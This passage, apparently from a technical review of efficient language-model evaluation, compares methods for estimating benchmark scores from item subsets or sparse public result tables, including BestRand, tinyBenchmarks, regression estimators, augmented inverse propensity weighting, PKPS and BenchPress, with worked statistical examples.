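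Rating an item takes 16 calls to a language model, whereas tinyBenchmarks needed answers from about 300 models for each item. A faster version uses a small network trained to imitate GPT-4o's ratings and can rate all 28,659 items of the Open LLM Leaderboard in under 20 minutes.

With 0.5% of those items, or 143, Scales++ had an average error of 2.9 points on the 95 most recent models. Bean and colleagues report that this is 63% lower than with random selection, which implies a random error of nearly 8 points. Sampling theory predicts a much smaller random error, about 3.1 points for a model that scores 70%. In another of their tests, random selection with 2% of the items had an error of 8.1 points, where the formula gives 1.5. Something other than sampling error must have inflated the baseline, and 2.9 points is about what random selection should achieve. Their figures for tinyBenchmarks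 are also inconsistent. In the text, its error rises from 3.9 to 6.3 points as the subset grows, but an appendix gives an average of 2.3 over five subset sizes.

The method's accuracy also varied by benchmark. Averaged over subset sizes, its error on MMLU was 2.4 points, compared with 3.5 for the method based on past results. On ARC, a set of school science questions, its error was 11.1 points, compared with 5.1 for the other method.

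Random selection doesn't need past results either, so it is the natural comparison. Ling and colleagues tested four other methods that choose items from their text alone, for example by covering as many different kinds of question as possible. On 12 benchmarks, these methods had errors of 5.1 to 5.8 points, averaged over subsets from 2% to 50%, compared with 2.9 for random selection. None of the four used ratings of mental demands, so this is only indirect evidence about Scales++, but it shows that a varied set of questions can be less representative than a random one.

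### BestRand: the best of many random subsets

In BestRand, Ling and colleagues use a few already available models, called probes, to avoid random subsets with a large common shift:

1. Draw a random pool of items, four times as large as the final subset, and run five probe models on it.
2. Calculate each probe's average score on the pool.
3. Draw 128 random subsets of the final size from the pool, and calculate each probe's average on each of them.
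4. Keep the subset with the smallest sum of squared differences between the probes' subset averages and pool averages. Give it to every new model and report the plain average.

Step 3 only reuses recorded answers, so it takes almost no compute. For a subset of 2% of MMLU, or 281 items, the pool has about 1,120 items. The five probes produce about 5,600 answers in total, 40% as many as one full run.

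The method removes the part of the common shift that can be predicted from the probes' results. If those results explain a share R² of the variation in the items' pass rates, matching the subset perfectly to the whole benchmark would leave sqrt(1 − R²) of the shift, or half of it when R² is 0.75. But the subset is matched to a pool four times its size, which can itself be too easy or too hard. When the subset is small, the pool's standard error is about half the subset's, so with 2% of the items, matching can't reduce the typical shift to less than about half its original size. This limit disappears once the subset has a quarter of the items, because the pool is then the whole benchmark.

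BestRand reduced the average error more on HellaSwag, where the models share much of their error, than on MMLU or GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On HellaSwag, it lowered the error by 32%, to 1.81 points, with 2% of the items, and by 47% with 50% of the items. At the smaller size, the reduction was 11% on MMLU and 3% on GPQA.

### The comparison on 70 benchmarks

Ling and colleagues replayed recorded results on 44 text benchmarks, 16 that include images and 10 agent benchmarks. The average errors, in percentage points, were:

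| Method | Text, 2% of items | Text, 20% | Text, 50% | Agents, 2% | Agents, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 7.4 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 13.3 | 3.7 |
| Anchor points | 7.7 | 6.4 | 4.7 | 12.4 | 7.2 |
| tinyBenchmarks | 7.5 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 13.1 | 3.8 |
| ZipBench | 6.5 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 12.2 | 3.9 |
| BestRand | 6.3 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 11.9 | 3.1 |

ZipBench (2026) adapts the item response approach to small calibration sets. It enlarges these sets by adding artificial models made by majority vote among real ones.

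The errors at 2% are large because many of the benchmarks are small. Two percent of MMLU is 281 items, but 2% of HumanEval is only three. The table therefore doesn't contradict the earlier result, which was an error of two points with 100 MMLU items.

Every method had only five calibration models, which put tinyBenchmarks at a serious disadvantage. Ling and colleagues ran it with ten abilities, so it had to estimate ten discriminations and a difficulty for each item from five results. It is almost surprising that it still came close to random selection. Anchor points have a similar problem, because five right-or-wrong answers can form only 32 patterns, so the method cannot separate items into more than 32 clusters. This probably explains why its error was still 4.7 points with half of the items. SparseEval, which trains a predictor of the full score, did worst, with errors of 12 to 20 points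 on text benchmarks even with half of the items.

Ling and colleagues then repeated the test on 12 text benchmarks with results from up to 1,000 models. The methods that learn from past results improved, but BestRand remained comparable to the best of them. Having few models to learn from therefore explains much of the gap in the table. An evaluator with a large leaderboard can reasonably use either kind of method, but one with only five models' results is better off with BestRand or a plain random draw.

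BestRand estimates scores better than random selection does, but it ranks models about equally well. With 20% of the items, the average rank correlation on text benchmarks was 0.942 for BestRand and 0.941 for random selection, and on agent benchmarks it was 0.905 for both. This is expected because the common shift hardly affects the order of the models, so the probes add almost nothing for someone who only wants a ranking.

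Items that separate models well can be much harder or easier than the rest of the benchmark, so a model's average on them can be a poor estimate of its full-benchmark score. DatBench selects the items whose results correlate most strongly with the full-benchmark score. On 12 benchmarks, its average error was 10.4 points, compared with 2.9 for random selection. metabench avoids this problem by first estimating a model's ability and then converting that estimate into a score.

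### Subsets of agent benchmarks

Savings would help most on agent tasks, but short tests are least accurate there. OSWorld, in which agents operate a desktop computer, has 361 tasks in the collection that Ling and colleagues used. The customer-service benchmark τ-bench has 165 and Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89, so a 2% sample of Terminal-Bench 2.0 is two tasks. On τ-bench, BestRand's average error was 19 points with 2% of the tasks, 5.1 with 20% and 2.5 with half. An evaluator who needs a score accurate to two or three points on a benchmark this small has to run about half of it.

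On OSWorld, tinyBenchmarks did slightly worse than random selection at five of the six subset sizes. With 20% of the tasks, its error was 4.5 points, compared with 3.6 for random selection and 2.9 for BestRand. The figures for tinyBenchmarks come from only three runs and the same five calibration models, so they are weak evidence against item response methods in general. But having so few models to calibrate on is common, because few agent benchmarks have complete results from hundreds of agents.

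The probes can also take a lot of compute. For a 20% subset, five probes must each run 80% of the tasks, which takes as much compute as four full runs. Each new model then saves 80% of a run. If the probes take as much compute to run as the new models, BestRand recovers the compute spent on them only after five new models, unless the probes' results already exist.

Agents often receive more than one kind of score, and a subset that represents a benchmark's success rates may not represent its costs or running times. Bench2Drive, a simulated driving test with 220 routes, measures success rate, driving quality, efficiency and smoothness. When Ling and colleagues kept half the routes and matched the probes on success rate alone, the error in efficiency was 3.1%, slightly worse than the 2.7% from random selection. When they matched all four measures, the error in efficiency fell to 1.7% and the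 success rate stayed as accurate as before.

Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Speedrun*, built short versions of four computer-use benchmarks, partly because one run of GPT-5.4 on a set of long tasks had cost about $4,000. They describe each task by two numbers per agent, its partial score and whether it fully completed the task. They then look for the subset with the lowest energy distance from the whole benchmark, which, apart from a scaling factor, is

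2 × (average distance between chosen tasks and all tasks) − (average distance among chosen tasks) − (average distance among all tasks)

The first term favours tasks that resemble the rest of the benchmark, and the second favours tasks that differ from one another. The search starts from 100 subsets and swaps one task at a time as long as this lowers the distance.

To decide how many tasks to keep, Aggarwal and colleagues left out one agent at a time, chose tasks using the other agents, and estimated the missing agent's results. They picked the smallest number of tasks at which the estimated and full results had a rank correlation of at least 0.95, and required the same with one task more and one task fewer. This gave 50 of 295 tasks in OSWorld, 26 of 143 in CUA-World and 38 of 184 in MyPCBench. In OSWorld 2.0, which has longer and harder tasks, they had to keep 52 of 63. Running GPT-6 Astra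 at high effort on OSWorld 2.0 costs $7.39 per task, so the short version saves about $80 of the $466 for a full run.

They also tried an automated search for better ways to select tasks, but its gains on the validation agents did not carry over to an agent the search had not seen. With so few agents and tasks, a selection method can easily overfit to the agents it learned from.

A high rank correlation is also easier to reach when the agents differ widely, and on the 50 OSWorld tasks their scores range from about 34% to 92%. The order near the top is much less certain. GPT-6 Astra scored 90.8% at low effort and 91.6% at its highest setting. That 0.8-point gap is less than half the value of one task, which is two points, and smaller than the 1.8-point standard deviation across five repeated runs at low effort.

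## Tests on models stronger than those used for calibration

Replay with a random split of the models is a poor guide for a developer testing a new flagship model, which should be better than every model in the response matrix by an unknown margin. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared 11 estimation methods. Most were more accurate than a plain random subset when the new models were similar to the old ones, but nearly all were less accurate than it when the new models were stronger.

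The comparison covers 19 benchmarks, each with complete results from 83 to 448 models. Eighteen test language, and the other is ImageNet, a set of 50,000 photographs for image classifiers. Each new model answered 50 items, and Zhang and colleagues repeated every experiment 100 times.

### Old and new models from the same pool

In the easier experiment, a random three quarters of the models served for calibration. Averaging a new model's results on 50 random items gave an average error of 4.8 points. Zhang and colleagues then kept the random items but replaced the average with a ridge regression. If x₁ to x₅₀ are the model's results on the items, the estimated score is

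w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + w₅₀x₅₀

The weights minimise

(sum of squared errors over the calibration models) + λ × (w₁² + … + w₅₀²)

The second term penalizes large weights. Without it, 50 weights and a constant could fit the scores of about 62 calibration models almost perfectly, mostly by matching chance patterns.

The regression cut the average error to 2.9 points. Trying 10,000 random subsets and keeping the one that worked best with regression lowered it only to 2.7. gp-IRT, the blended estimator from tinyBenchmarks, had an error of 3.3 with items picked by clustering. Most of the gain therefore came from a better way of turning answers into a score, and much less from the choice of items.

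A simplified example shows where the gain comes from. Suppose the models' full scores average 50% with a standard deviation of 10 points, and their results correlate at 0.5 across items. A plain average of 50 items has a standard error of 7.1 points. Because the calibration models' full scores are known, the regression can correct for a subset that is too easy or too hard. Removing this shift, which the models share, reduces the error to 5.0 points. The regression also pulls each estimate towards the calibration models' average, since an unusually high result is partly luck. The error is smallest when the estimate keeps 10²/(10² + 5²), or 80%, of its distance from that average. The typical error is then 4.5 points, 37% less than with the plain average. Zhang and colleagues also measured an average reduction of 37%, though the match is this close partly because of the round numbers in the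 example.

They conclude that plain random sampling beats every other method if it gets twice as many items. Their own averages don't quite support this. Random sampling with 100 items had an average error of 3.3 points, while the two regressions had errors of 2.9 and 2.7 with only 50. Random sampling with 200 items did about as well as the regressions with 100.

Careful selection can also help. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, add items one at a time, choosing those that are informative about the full score and overlap little with the items already chosen. They also let the regression use pairs of items. With 30 calibration models, this method beat the 10,000-subset search on benchmarks with right-or-wrong marks. With very few calibration models, it did poorly and gp-IRT had lower errors.

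### Weak calibration models and strong new ones

In the harder experiment, Zhang and colleagues ranked all the models by their full scores, calibrated on the weakest half and tested the top 30%. The table gives the average errors, in percentage points, over the 19 benchmarks.

| Method | Same pool, 50 items | Same pool, 200 items | Stronger models, 50 items | Stronger models, 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
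| Random items, plain average | 4.8 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Random items, regression | 2.9 | 1.5 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Best of 10,000 subsets, regression | 2.7 | 1.4 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| Lasso (a penalty that leaves only a few items with any weight) | 3.6 | 2.2 | 16.6 | 14.6 |
| Items and weights optimised together | 3.0 | 1.9 | 8.2 | 7.0 |
| Principal components (filling in the matrix from a few patterns) | 3.7 | 2.1 | 14.9 | 9.3 |
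| Anchor points, weighted average | 4.9 | 3.2 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| Anchor points, regression | 3.6 | 4.1 | 13.4 | 11.2 |
| p-IRT | 3.5 | 1.3 | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| gp-IRT | 3.3 | 1.4 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Augmented inverse propensity weighting | 3.3 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

The regression on random items went from one of the best methods to one of the worst, with an error of 13.6 points. Much of this decline comes from its pull towards the old models' average. If the scores in the example follow a normal distribution, the weakest half averages 42% with a standard deviation of 6 points, and the top 30% averages 62%. The regression now keeps only 6²/(6² + 5²), or 59%, of the distance from 42%, because the calibration models differ less from one another. It therefore estimates 54% for a typical strong model, which is eight points too low.

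The real regressions did even worse than that, probably because of the hardest items. If every calibration model fails an item, the data can't link passing it to a higher score. The penalty then sets the item's weight to zero, so a new model that solves it gets no credit.

Adding items barely helps, because the error comes from bias rather than noise. With 200 items, the regression was still off by 11.1 points, more than five times the error of the plain average. Bowyer and colleagues find a milder bias of the same kind in their own method, which scores the strongest models too low and the weakest too high. They warn against using it on models much better or worse than the calibration models.

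The item response methods did far better. An ability estimate can go beyond the range of the calibration models, and gp-IRT also relies partly on a weighted average of the new model's own answers. Still, gp-IRT's error of 4.7 points was no better than the 4.6 points of plain random sampling, which doesn't require fitting an item response model.

### Correcting the predictions with the new model's own answers

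Augmented inverse propensity weighting was the only method that still beat plain random sampling on average. It comes from statistical work on missing data, and Zhang and colleagues adapted it to benchmarks. The evaluator predicts the new model's result on every item from the results of other models, then uses the answered items to correct the predictions:

estimate = (average prediction over all items) + (average of result minus prediction over the answered items)

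Suppose the prediction for each item is the share of calibration models that pass it. These shares average 60% over the whole benchmark and 66% over the 50 random items, and the new model gets 76% on those 50. The predictions for them were 10 points too low on average, so the estimate for the whole benchmark is 60 + 10, or 70%. The plain average of 76% would be too high an estimate if the drawn items are easier than the benchmark average for the new model, as they were for the old ones.

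The name comes from the general version, which divides each observed correction by the item's chance of entering the sample (its propensity). In a simple random subset, every item has the same chance, so this reduces to an ordinary average.

Even when the predictions are bad, the estimate approaches the full-benchmark score as the subset grows. Because the items are chosen at random, the average correction on the answered items approaches the average correction needed on the whole benchmark, and the predictions cancel out of the formula. Statisticians call such an estimator consistent. The ordinary regression lacks this guarantee because its predictions are never compared with the new model's actual results.

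How much the method gains does depend on the predictions. The standard error of a random subset was cσ, where σ is the standard deviation of the model's results across items. With predictions, only the part they fail to explain can cause sampling error. If predictions and results correlate at r across items, and the predictions are on the right scale, the standard error is

cσ × sqrt(1 − r²)

A correlation of 0.7 lowers the standard error by 29%, one of 0.5 by 13%, and one of 0.3 by only 5%.

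Zhang and colleagues predict each new model's results with a separate ridge regression. They fit it to the answered items, where it gives more weight to calibration models with similar results. If no calibration model is similar, the penalty shrinks the weights towards zero, every item gets nearly the same prediction, and the estimate is close to the plain average.

With models from the same pool, the method's error was 3.3 points, on average 30% lower than that of random sampling. With stronger models, it was 4.0 points, and the average reduction was 12.6%. By the formula above, correlations of about 0.7 and 0.5 would produce these reductions. The method had a lower error than random sampling on 18 of the 19 benchmarks in the harder experiment, so the gain is dependable but small. With 200 items, the average reduction shrank to 2.3%. Bowyer and colleagues repeated the weak-to-strong test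 and also found that this approach did best, though it did worse than their own method when the models were alike.

### Why stronger models are hard to predict

Zhang and colleagues trace the failures to model similarity. To measure the similarity of two models, they take the share of items that both get right or both get wrong, subtract the share expected if the two sets of results were unrelated, and divide by the largest value this difference could take. The result is 1 for identical patterns and 0 for unrelated ones. They then average it over all the calibration models.

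For almost every method except random sampling, errors were larger for less similar models. These errors are divided by the model's σ, because scores close to 0% or 100% are easier to estimate. For the regression on random items, the correlation between similarity and error was below −0.2 on 13 of the 19 benchmarks. Even the bias-corrected method's error depended on similarity. On ImageNet, its average error with 50 images was lower than that of random sampling with 100, but random sampling was better for the least similar models.

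A stronger model is almost by definition less similar to weaker ones. If a model that scores 90% and an older one that scores 60% had unrelated results, they would agree on 58% of the items. They can agree on at most 70%, which happens when the stronger model passes everything the weaker one passes. Their similarity is therefore at most 0.12/0.42, or about 0.29.

A stronger model's results are hardest to predict on the items that every old model failed. Suppose these make up 40% of a benchmark, and a new model passes half of them along with all the other items, for a score of 80%. The response matrix can't be used to predict which half it will pass, because the old results are the same on all of them. A random sample of 50 items would give a standard error of 5.7 points. Perfect predictions on the other 60% of the benchmark would lower it only to 4.5. To reduce it further, the evaluator has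 to run the new model on more of the hard items.

The experiment is a harsher test than most real releases. It leaves out the models between the weakest half and the top 30%, whereas a developer would normally have results from the previous generation. Maia Polo and colleagues found an error of about two points for the most recent models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. The two results are compatible, because many new entries on the leaderboard are modified versions of existing models and aren't necessarily stronger. A frontier release probably falls between the two experiments, and closer to the harsher one if it is much more capable than earlier models.

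### Choosing items for each new model

If new models don't resemble the average old model, perhaps each one should have its own short test. *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (2025) proposes a method called TailoredBench:

1. Run the new model on ten items that represent the benchmark well for the calibration models as a whole.
2. Find the calibration models whose results on those ten items are closest to the new model's.
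3. Cluster the benchmark's items again using only these models' results, keep the original ten as cluster representatives, and add more until there are 20 to 40.
4. Estimate the results on unanswered items from each cluster's representative, adjusted for how much easier or harder the similar models found the other items.

On five benchmarks, the average error was 31.4% lower than with the best of three other methods: random sampling, anchor points and gp-IRT. The gains varied a lot. With 20 items, the error fell from 6.0 to 2.0 points on HellaSwag but only from 3.8 to 3.6 on POPE, which tests whether models describe objects that aren't in an image.

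This is weak evidence about frontier models, because *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* splits the models at random. The comparison also omits regression on random items, a simple method that did very well in Zhang and colleagues' same-pool test. And the procedure gives every new model the same number of "similar" models, even if none of them is close. Tailoring should help with an unusual model if a few earlier models resemble it, for example because they also specialise in code, but a model that solves problems no earlier model could solve has no such match.

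### Newer calibration data

Adding recent models to the calibration set addresses the problem more directly. Ndzomga recommends this for agent benchmarks. He tested a rule that keeps only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved, which removed between 44% and 70% of the tasks. When he predicted each agent's rank from the agents submitted before it, the rank correlation with the full benchmark was between 0.90 and 0.98 on seven benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which had by far the most agents, random subsets of the same size did equally well on average across his tests.

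The chosen tasks become less informative as agents improve, because a task with a 90% pass rate gives little more than a third as much information as one with a 50% pass rate. Ndzomga suggests refitting the regression weights after every five to ten new agents and running the full benchmark after a large jump in capability. He would choose new tasks if the rank correlation on occasional full runs falls below 0.75. That threshold seems too low, since a correlation of 0.75 means about one in five pairs of agents is ranked in the wrong order.

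A new agent can also differ from the agents used for calibration without being stronger. A new scaffold can change which tasks an agent solves while leaving its overall score about the same. Results from another scaffold may then be poor predictors, even if the underlying model hasn't changed. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* measures how consistently different scaffolds rank the same models on the same tasks, on a scale where 1 means perfect consistency. Its estimates range from 0.15 on Online Mind2Web to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing published research, although the lower figure is very uncertain.

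The first model of a new generation needs a full run before its results can be used to refresh the calibration, so the savings come only from testing later models.

The most encouraging evidence on shifts over time comes from Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*. They sorted 4,400 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard by release date, calibrated on the older half and tested the newer half. Their method uses the same kind of correction as augmented inverse propensity weighting, but it chooses the questions one at a time and favours those whose results are hard to predict. If question j has probability q of being next, a predicted chance of success p and an actual result z, drawing it gives the estimate

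(average prediction over all N questions) + (z − p)/(Nq)

When the correction is averaged over all the questions that could have come next, the q's cancel, leaving the average prediction error over the whole benchmark. Each prediction uses only earlier answers, so the estimate is exactly unbiased at any test length, no matter how outdated the calibration models are.

With complete records for the older models, the method needed a quarter to a fifth as many questions as uniform sampling to reach the same error margins. Part of that gain may come from a weak baseline. Wu and colleagues' version of uniform sampling selects each question independently, so the number of questions varies by chance. For a model that answers 50% of questions correctly, this doubles the variance compared with drawing a fixed number. The strongest alternative they tried needed 1.8 to 2.4 times as many questions as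 their method for the same error margins.

About 95% of their 95% intervals contained the true score, and this hardly varied with a model's release date or accuracy. The test is easier than Zhang and colleagues' weak-to-strong split, because it sorts models by date, uses 2,200 for calibration, and has at least 240 answers from each new model, which give the method a good deal of information about it. More results from a new model also help when predicting whole-benchmark scores. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicted new models' scores using older models' results, with a median error of 9.2 points when one of the new model's scores was known and 2.6 when ten were. In Wu and colleagues' method, outdated calibration data widen the error margins without biasing the score, so an evaluator can see from the margins when a new model needs more questions.

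## Recovering missing results when models answered different questions

Most of the methods so far need calibration models that all answered the same items, but public records rarely meet this requirement. Every Eval Ever, a community collection of item-level results, covers 165 models and 36 benchmarks. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (Helm, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the collection has results for only 15% of possible model-benchmark pairs and that 59% of model pairs have no benchmark in common. Balanced booklets also leave much of the response matrix empty, but their designers place the gaps so that the blocks overlap. In AI records, the gaps mostly come from cost, habit and developers' decisions about what to publish.

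### Comparing answers to similar questions

If two models never answered the same question, their answers to similar questions may still show how alike they are. Helm and colleagues' method, the Product Kernel Perspective Space (PKPS), uses the text of the questions and answers:

1. Convert every question and answer into a list of numbers with an embedding model, which gives similar texts similar lists.
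2. For models i and j, pair each question that i answered with each question that j answered. For each pair, calculate the similarity of the questions, k, and of the answers, r. The models' affinity is A(i, j) = (sum of k × r) / (sum of k).
3. Turn the affinities into squared distances, A(i, i) + A(j, j) − 2A(i, j), and place the models in an eight-dimensional space that reproduces these distances as closely as possible.
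4. Estimate a new model's score on a task by averaging the scores of the five nearest models, with more weight on closer ones.

Suppose two models each answered two questions, giving four pairs. One pair consists of two algebra questions, with k = 0.9 and r = 0.8. The other three pairs are on unrelated topics, with k = 0.1 and r = 0.2. The affinity is (0.72 + 0.06)/1.2, or 0.65. A plain average of the four answer similarities would be 0.35, mainly because three of the pairs are on unrelated topics. An earlier version of the method counted only identical questions, so it could not have compared these two models.

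Helm and colleagues tested PKPS on 93 models and 18 tasks from HELM, and on 45 models and 16 tasks from Every Eval Ever. Each model answered its own random selection of questions in every task. When predicting a model's score, they left out all other models from the same developer, which makes the test harder. The table gives the average errors in percentage points. The Rasch figures for HELM exclude five translation tasks because those tasks don't have right-or-wrong marks.

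| Method | HELM, 1 question per task | HELM, 8 questions | Every Eval Ever, 1 question | Every Eval Ever, 8 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the model's own answers | 29.2 | 9.2 | 22.4 | 8.1 |
| Rasch model | 34.8 | 34.3 | 15.7 | 13.9 |
| PKPS | 13.7 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| Blend of PKPS and own average | 12.6 | 7.3 | 6.8 | 5.0 |

With one question per task, the plain average is easy to beat, because a single right-or-wrong answer gives a score of either 0% or 100%. PKPS also uses the model's answers on all the other tasks, which means 18 answers in total on HELM. With eight questions per task, PKPS alone was worse than the plain average on HELM, and only the blend was better.

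The Rasch model's poor results are weak evidence about item response models in general. Helm and colleagues estimated item difficulties from the largest block of questions that a group of models had all answered, and such a block is tiny when every model gets different questions. Analysts of school surveys instead fit the item response model to all the available answers, which would probably have worked better here too.

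The small-budget test also assumes that the evaluator already knows the other models' full scores on each task, because step 4 averages those scores. A second test is closer to a real table with gaps. Each model had results on about half of the tasks, based on half of the available questions, and the method had to predict its scores on the remaining tasks. On HELM, PKPS had an error of 10.4 points, compared with 10.5 for a method that used only the table of scores. On Every Eval Ever, the errors were 7.0 and 9.6 points. The text of the answers therefore helped on Every Eval Ever but made almost no difference on HELM.

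The distances depend on what the models wrote, not on whether it was correct. A model that writes like the strongest models but makes more mistakes could therefore get too high an estimate, at least until the evaluator has enough marked answers to give the plain average more weight in the blend.

### Whole benchmarks on one scale

Developers often publish one score per benchmark and no results for single items. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, treat each benchmark as if it were one large item:

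score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. This is the two-parameter formula, except that it gives an average score instead of the chance of one correct answer. The slope is low for a benchmark that mixes very easy and very hard questions, because scores on it rise slowly as models improve.

Ho and colleagues fitted the formula by least squares to 1,324 scores, about a fifth of those possible for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. To fix the scale, they gave WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

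Models tested on two benchmarks link them, as shared blocks of questions link the booklets of a school survey. A chain of such links can connect models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Ho and colleagues left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks because those models add little overlap.

For example, they put GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 (at high effort) at 2.65. With WinoGrande's difficulty and slope, the formula gives scores of 83% and 93%. On a harder benchmark with a difficulty of 2.1 and a slope of 3, it would give 18% and 84%. WinoGrande hardly separates the two models, but it helps compare GPT-4 with much weaker ones. GPT-4's results on both benchmarks put all of these models on one scale.

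The links are weakest at the difficult end of the scale. When a benchmark is new, few models do well on it, so most scores lie on the flat lower part of the curve. Ho and colleagues think they somewhat overestimate the difficulty of such benchmarks for this reason.

They also acknowledge that one number can't fully describe a model. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the formula explained 71% of the variation between models on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified. On GeoBench, a test with images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. These differences can come from specialisation or optimising for a particular benchmark.

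Ho and colleagues acknowledge another problem with using average scores. If someone split a benchmark into two similar halves and entered both, the benchmark would count about twice as much, although no answer had changed. In a model fitted to single items, the split would make no difference. Ordinary least squares also treats a score from a few dozen questions and one from MMLU's 14,000 as equally precise. Ho and colleagues chose averages because many benchmarks don't release item-level results, and they recommend moving to item-level data.

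Epoch AI, the research group where several of them work, uses the method in its Epoch Capabilities Index. It keeps updating the index with new scores and reports it in different units.

### Filling in the empty cells

BenchPress, the prediction method in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, allows for more than one kind of strength. It uses a table of public scores that originally covered 188 models and 316 benchmarks and was 7.6% full. After merging near-duplicates and dropping models and benchmarks with few scores, the researchers had 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with 23.3% of the cells filled. BenchPress predicts the rest as follows:

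1. Convert each percentage score s to ln(s/(100 − s)), which spreads out scores near 0% and 100%. Rescale each benchmark's scores to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
2. Predict each cell as overall average + model's offset + benchmark's offset + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂. The offsets say how far the averages of the model and the benchmark are from the overall average. The two u's belong to the model and the two v's to the benchmark.
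3. Find the u's and v's by alternating. Hold the v's fixed and fit each model's u's by ridge regression, then hold the u's fixed and fit the v's, and repeat.
4. Convert the predictions back to percentages.

Suppose a benchmark's converted scores average 0.4, which corresponds to 60%, with a standard deviation of 0.8. A model that is usually one standard deviation above average would have a predicted converted score of 1.2, or 77%. If the model is especially good at this kind of task and the two products add 0.3 standard deviations, the prediction rises to 1.44, or 81%. Using two products per cell gave the lowest errors on hidden scores, and adding more made the predictions worse.

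When the researchers hid half of each model's known scores, the median prediction error was 4.6 points. Some of the error comes from the table, which mixes scores from different prompts, settings and testing software. The software alone can shift a score by more than five points. The completed table put 92% of model pairs in the right order when their scores on a benchmark were at least five points apart, and 84% of all pairs, including near-ties.

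Someone deciding whether to skip an expensive benchmark also needs to know which predictions to trust. BenchPress therefore uses a separate predictor to estimate how large its errors are. This predictor uses how much several methods' predictions for a cell differ, how many scores the model and the benchmark already have, and whether the table includes closely correlated models and benchmarks. The median error was 1.8 points for the most trusted fifth of the predictions and 3.1 for the most trusted three fifths. An evaluator could accept those predictions and run the benchmarks for the rest.

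The researchers also looked for the best five benchmarks to run on every model. GPQA Diamond, HLE, Codeforces, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1 could reproduce the known scores with a median error of 3.9 points. That figure is too optimistic for a new model, because it includes the five measured benchmarks as predictions with no error, and because the five were chosen using the same scores they were then tested on.

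### Five benchmarks chosen on older models

Smola (2026), in *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, tested such choices on models that had played no part in the selection. The method he recommends looks for a good stand-in for every benchmark. If r(i, j) is the correlation between benchmarks i and j, with negative values set to zero, it seeks the set that maximises

sum over all benchmarks j of the largest r(i, j) among the chosen benchmarks i

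It adds one benchmark at a time, always the one that raises the sum most. A linear regression based on the same correlations then predicts the other scores.

Choosing subjects carefully gained very little on MMLU. With each of the 57 subjects treated as a benchmark and scores from 5,452 models, five chosen subjects explained 92% of the variation in the other scores, and five random subjects explained 89%. On an earlier BenchPress table of 83 models and 49 benchmarks, with a third of its scores filled in, none of six selection methods was significantly better than a random choice. The best method explained 6% of the variation with five benchmarks, compared with 12% for random ones. Smola attributes this to the correlations, which are hard to estimate when few models share scores. His predictor differs from BenchPress, but the result gives reason to doubt that the five benchmarks above are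 much better than another varied set.

Smola also chose benchmarks using older models and predicted the results of newer ones. For HELM Lite, he used 30 models from the first release to predict 61 later ones. Five benchmarks explained 72% of the variation, slightly more than the 69% they explained when the models were split at random into groups of the same sizes. At first sight, the newer models were no harder to predict.

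However, this measure compares the errors with those from always predicting the older models' average. Suppose the new models score two standard deviations above that average and differ by only half a standard deviation. Predicting the same high score for all of them would explain 94% of the variation on this measure without showing which new model is better. When Smola instead compared the errors with those from predicting the new models' own average, the five HELM Lite benchmarks explained 37% of the variation, 31 percentage points less than with random splits. The newer models were therefore harder to tell apart, whichever selection method he used.

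The correction made an even larger difference on Epoch AI's benchmark data, split at January 2025. The uncorrected figure was 64%, but after the correction, every selection method did worse than predicting the new models' average on each benchmark. On the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, by contrast, the uncorrected results were slightly better for newer models than for random splits.

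BenchPress also predicted results for the newest third of the models better when it learned from the middle third than from the oldest. A small set of benchmarks can also fail to predict results on a new kind of task. When Smola hid a whole group of related benchmarks during selection, on two of his main tables the selected benchmarks predicted that group no better than random ones did.

### Planned gaps and withheld scores

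Helm and colleagues created the gaps in their tests at random, and the BenchPress researchers hid known scores at random, but real gaps follow a pattern. Smola bases his estimates on the assumption that scores are "missing at random", which he considers unlikely because a model's age, developer and popularity affect which benchmarks people run on it.

Despite its name, that condition doesn't require gaps to be spread evenly. Let Y be the known scores, W the missing ones, G the pattern of gaps and θ the capabilities and difficulties we want to estimate. The probability of everything the analyst can see is

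P(Y, G | θ) = sum over possible W of P(Y, W | θ) × P(G | Y, W)

If the gaps don't depend on the missing scores, the last factor is the same for every W and moves outside the sum, leaving P(Y | θ) × P(G | Y). Because P(G | Y) doesn't involve θ, the best estimate of θ is the same whether or not the analyst models the gaps. Planned random gaps satisfy the condition because the evaluator assigns the questions before seeing any answers. The condition also holds if an evaluator skips a hard benchmark because the model failed an easy one, provided the easy score is in the table.

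This result applies to methods that fit a suitable probability model to all the known scores. Simple averages can still mislead, because the average on a benchmark that only strong models have run describes only strong models. A weak model that has taken only easy tests alongside other weak models may look average, so a method based on averages would predict that it scores as well as a typical strong model on the hard benchmark. BenchPress starts from averages like these, so its two products have to correct for the difference between the groups of models that took each test.

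A developer who leaves out poor scores breaks the condition, because whether a score is missing then depends on the score itself. Suppose a model's scores on many equally difficult benchmarks follow a normal distribution with a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of 8 points, and the developer publishes only the better half. The published scores average 66.4% and the withheld ones 53.6%. A method that estimates the model's ability from the published scores will predict about 66% for the withheld ones, which is 13 points too high on average. The Epoch formula would overestimate the model's capability for the same reason.

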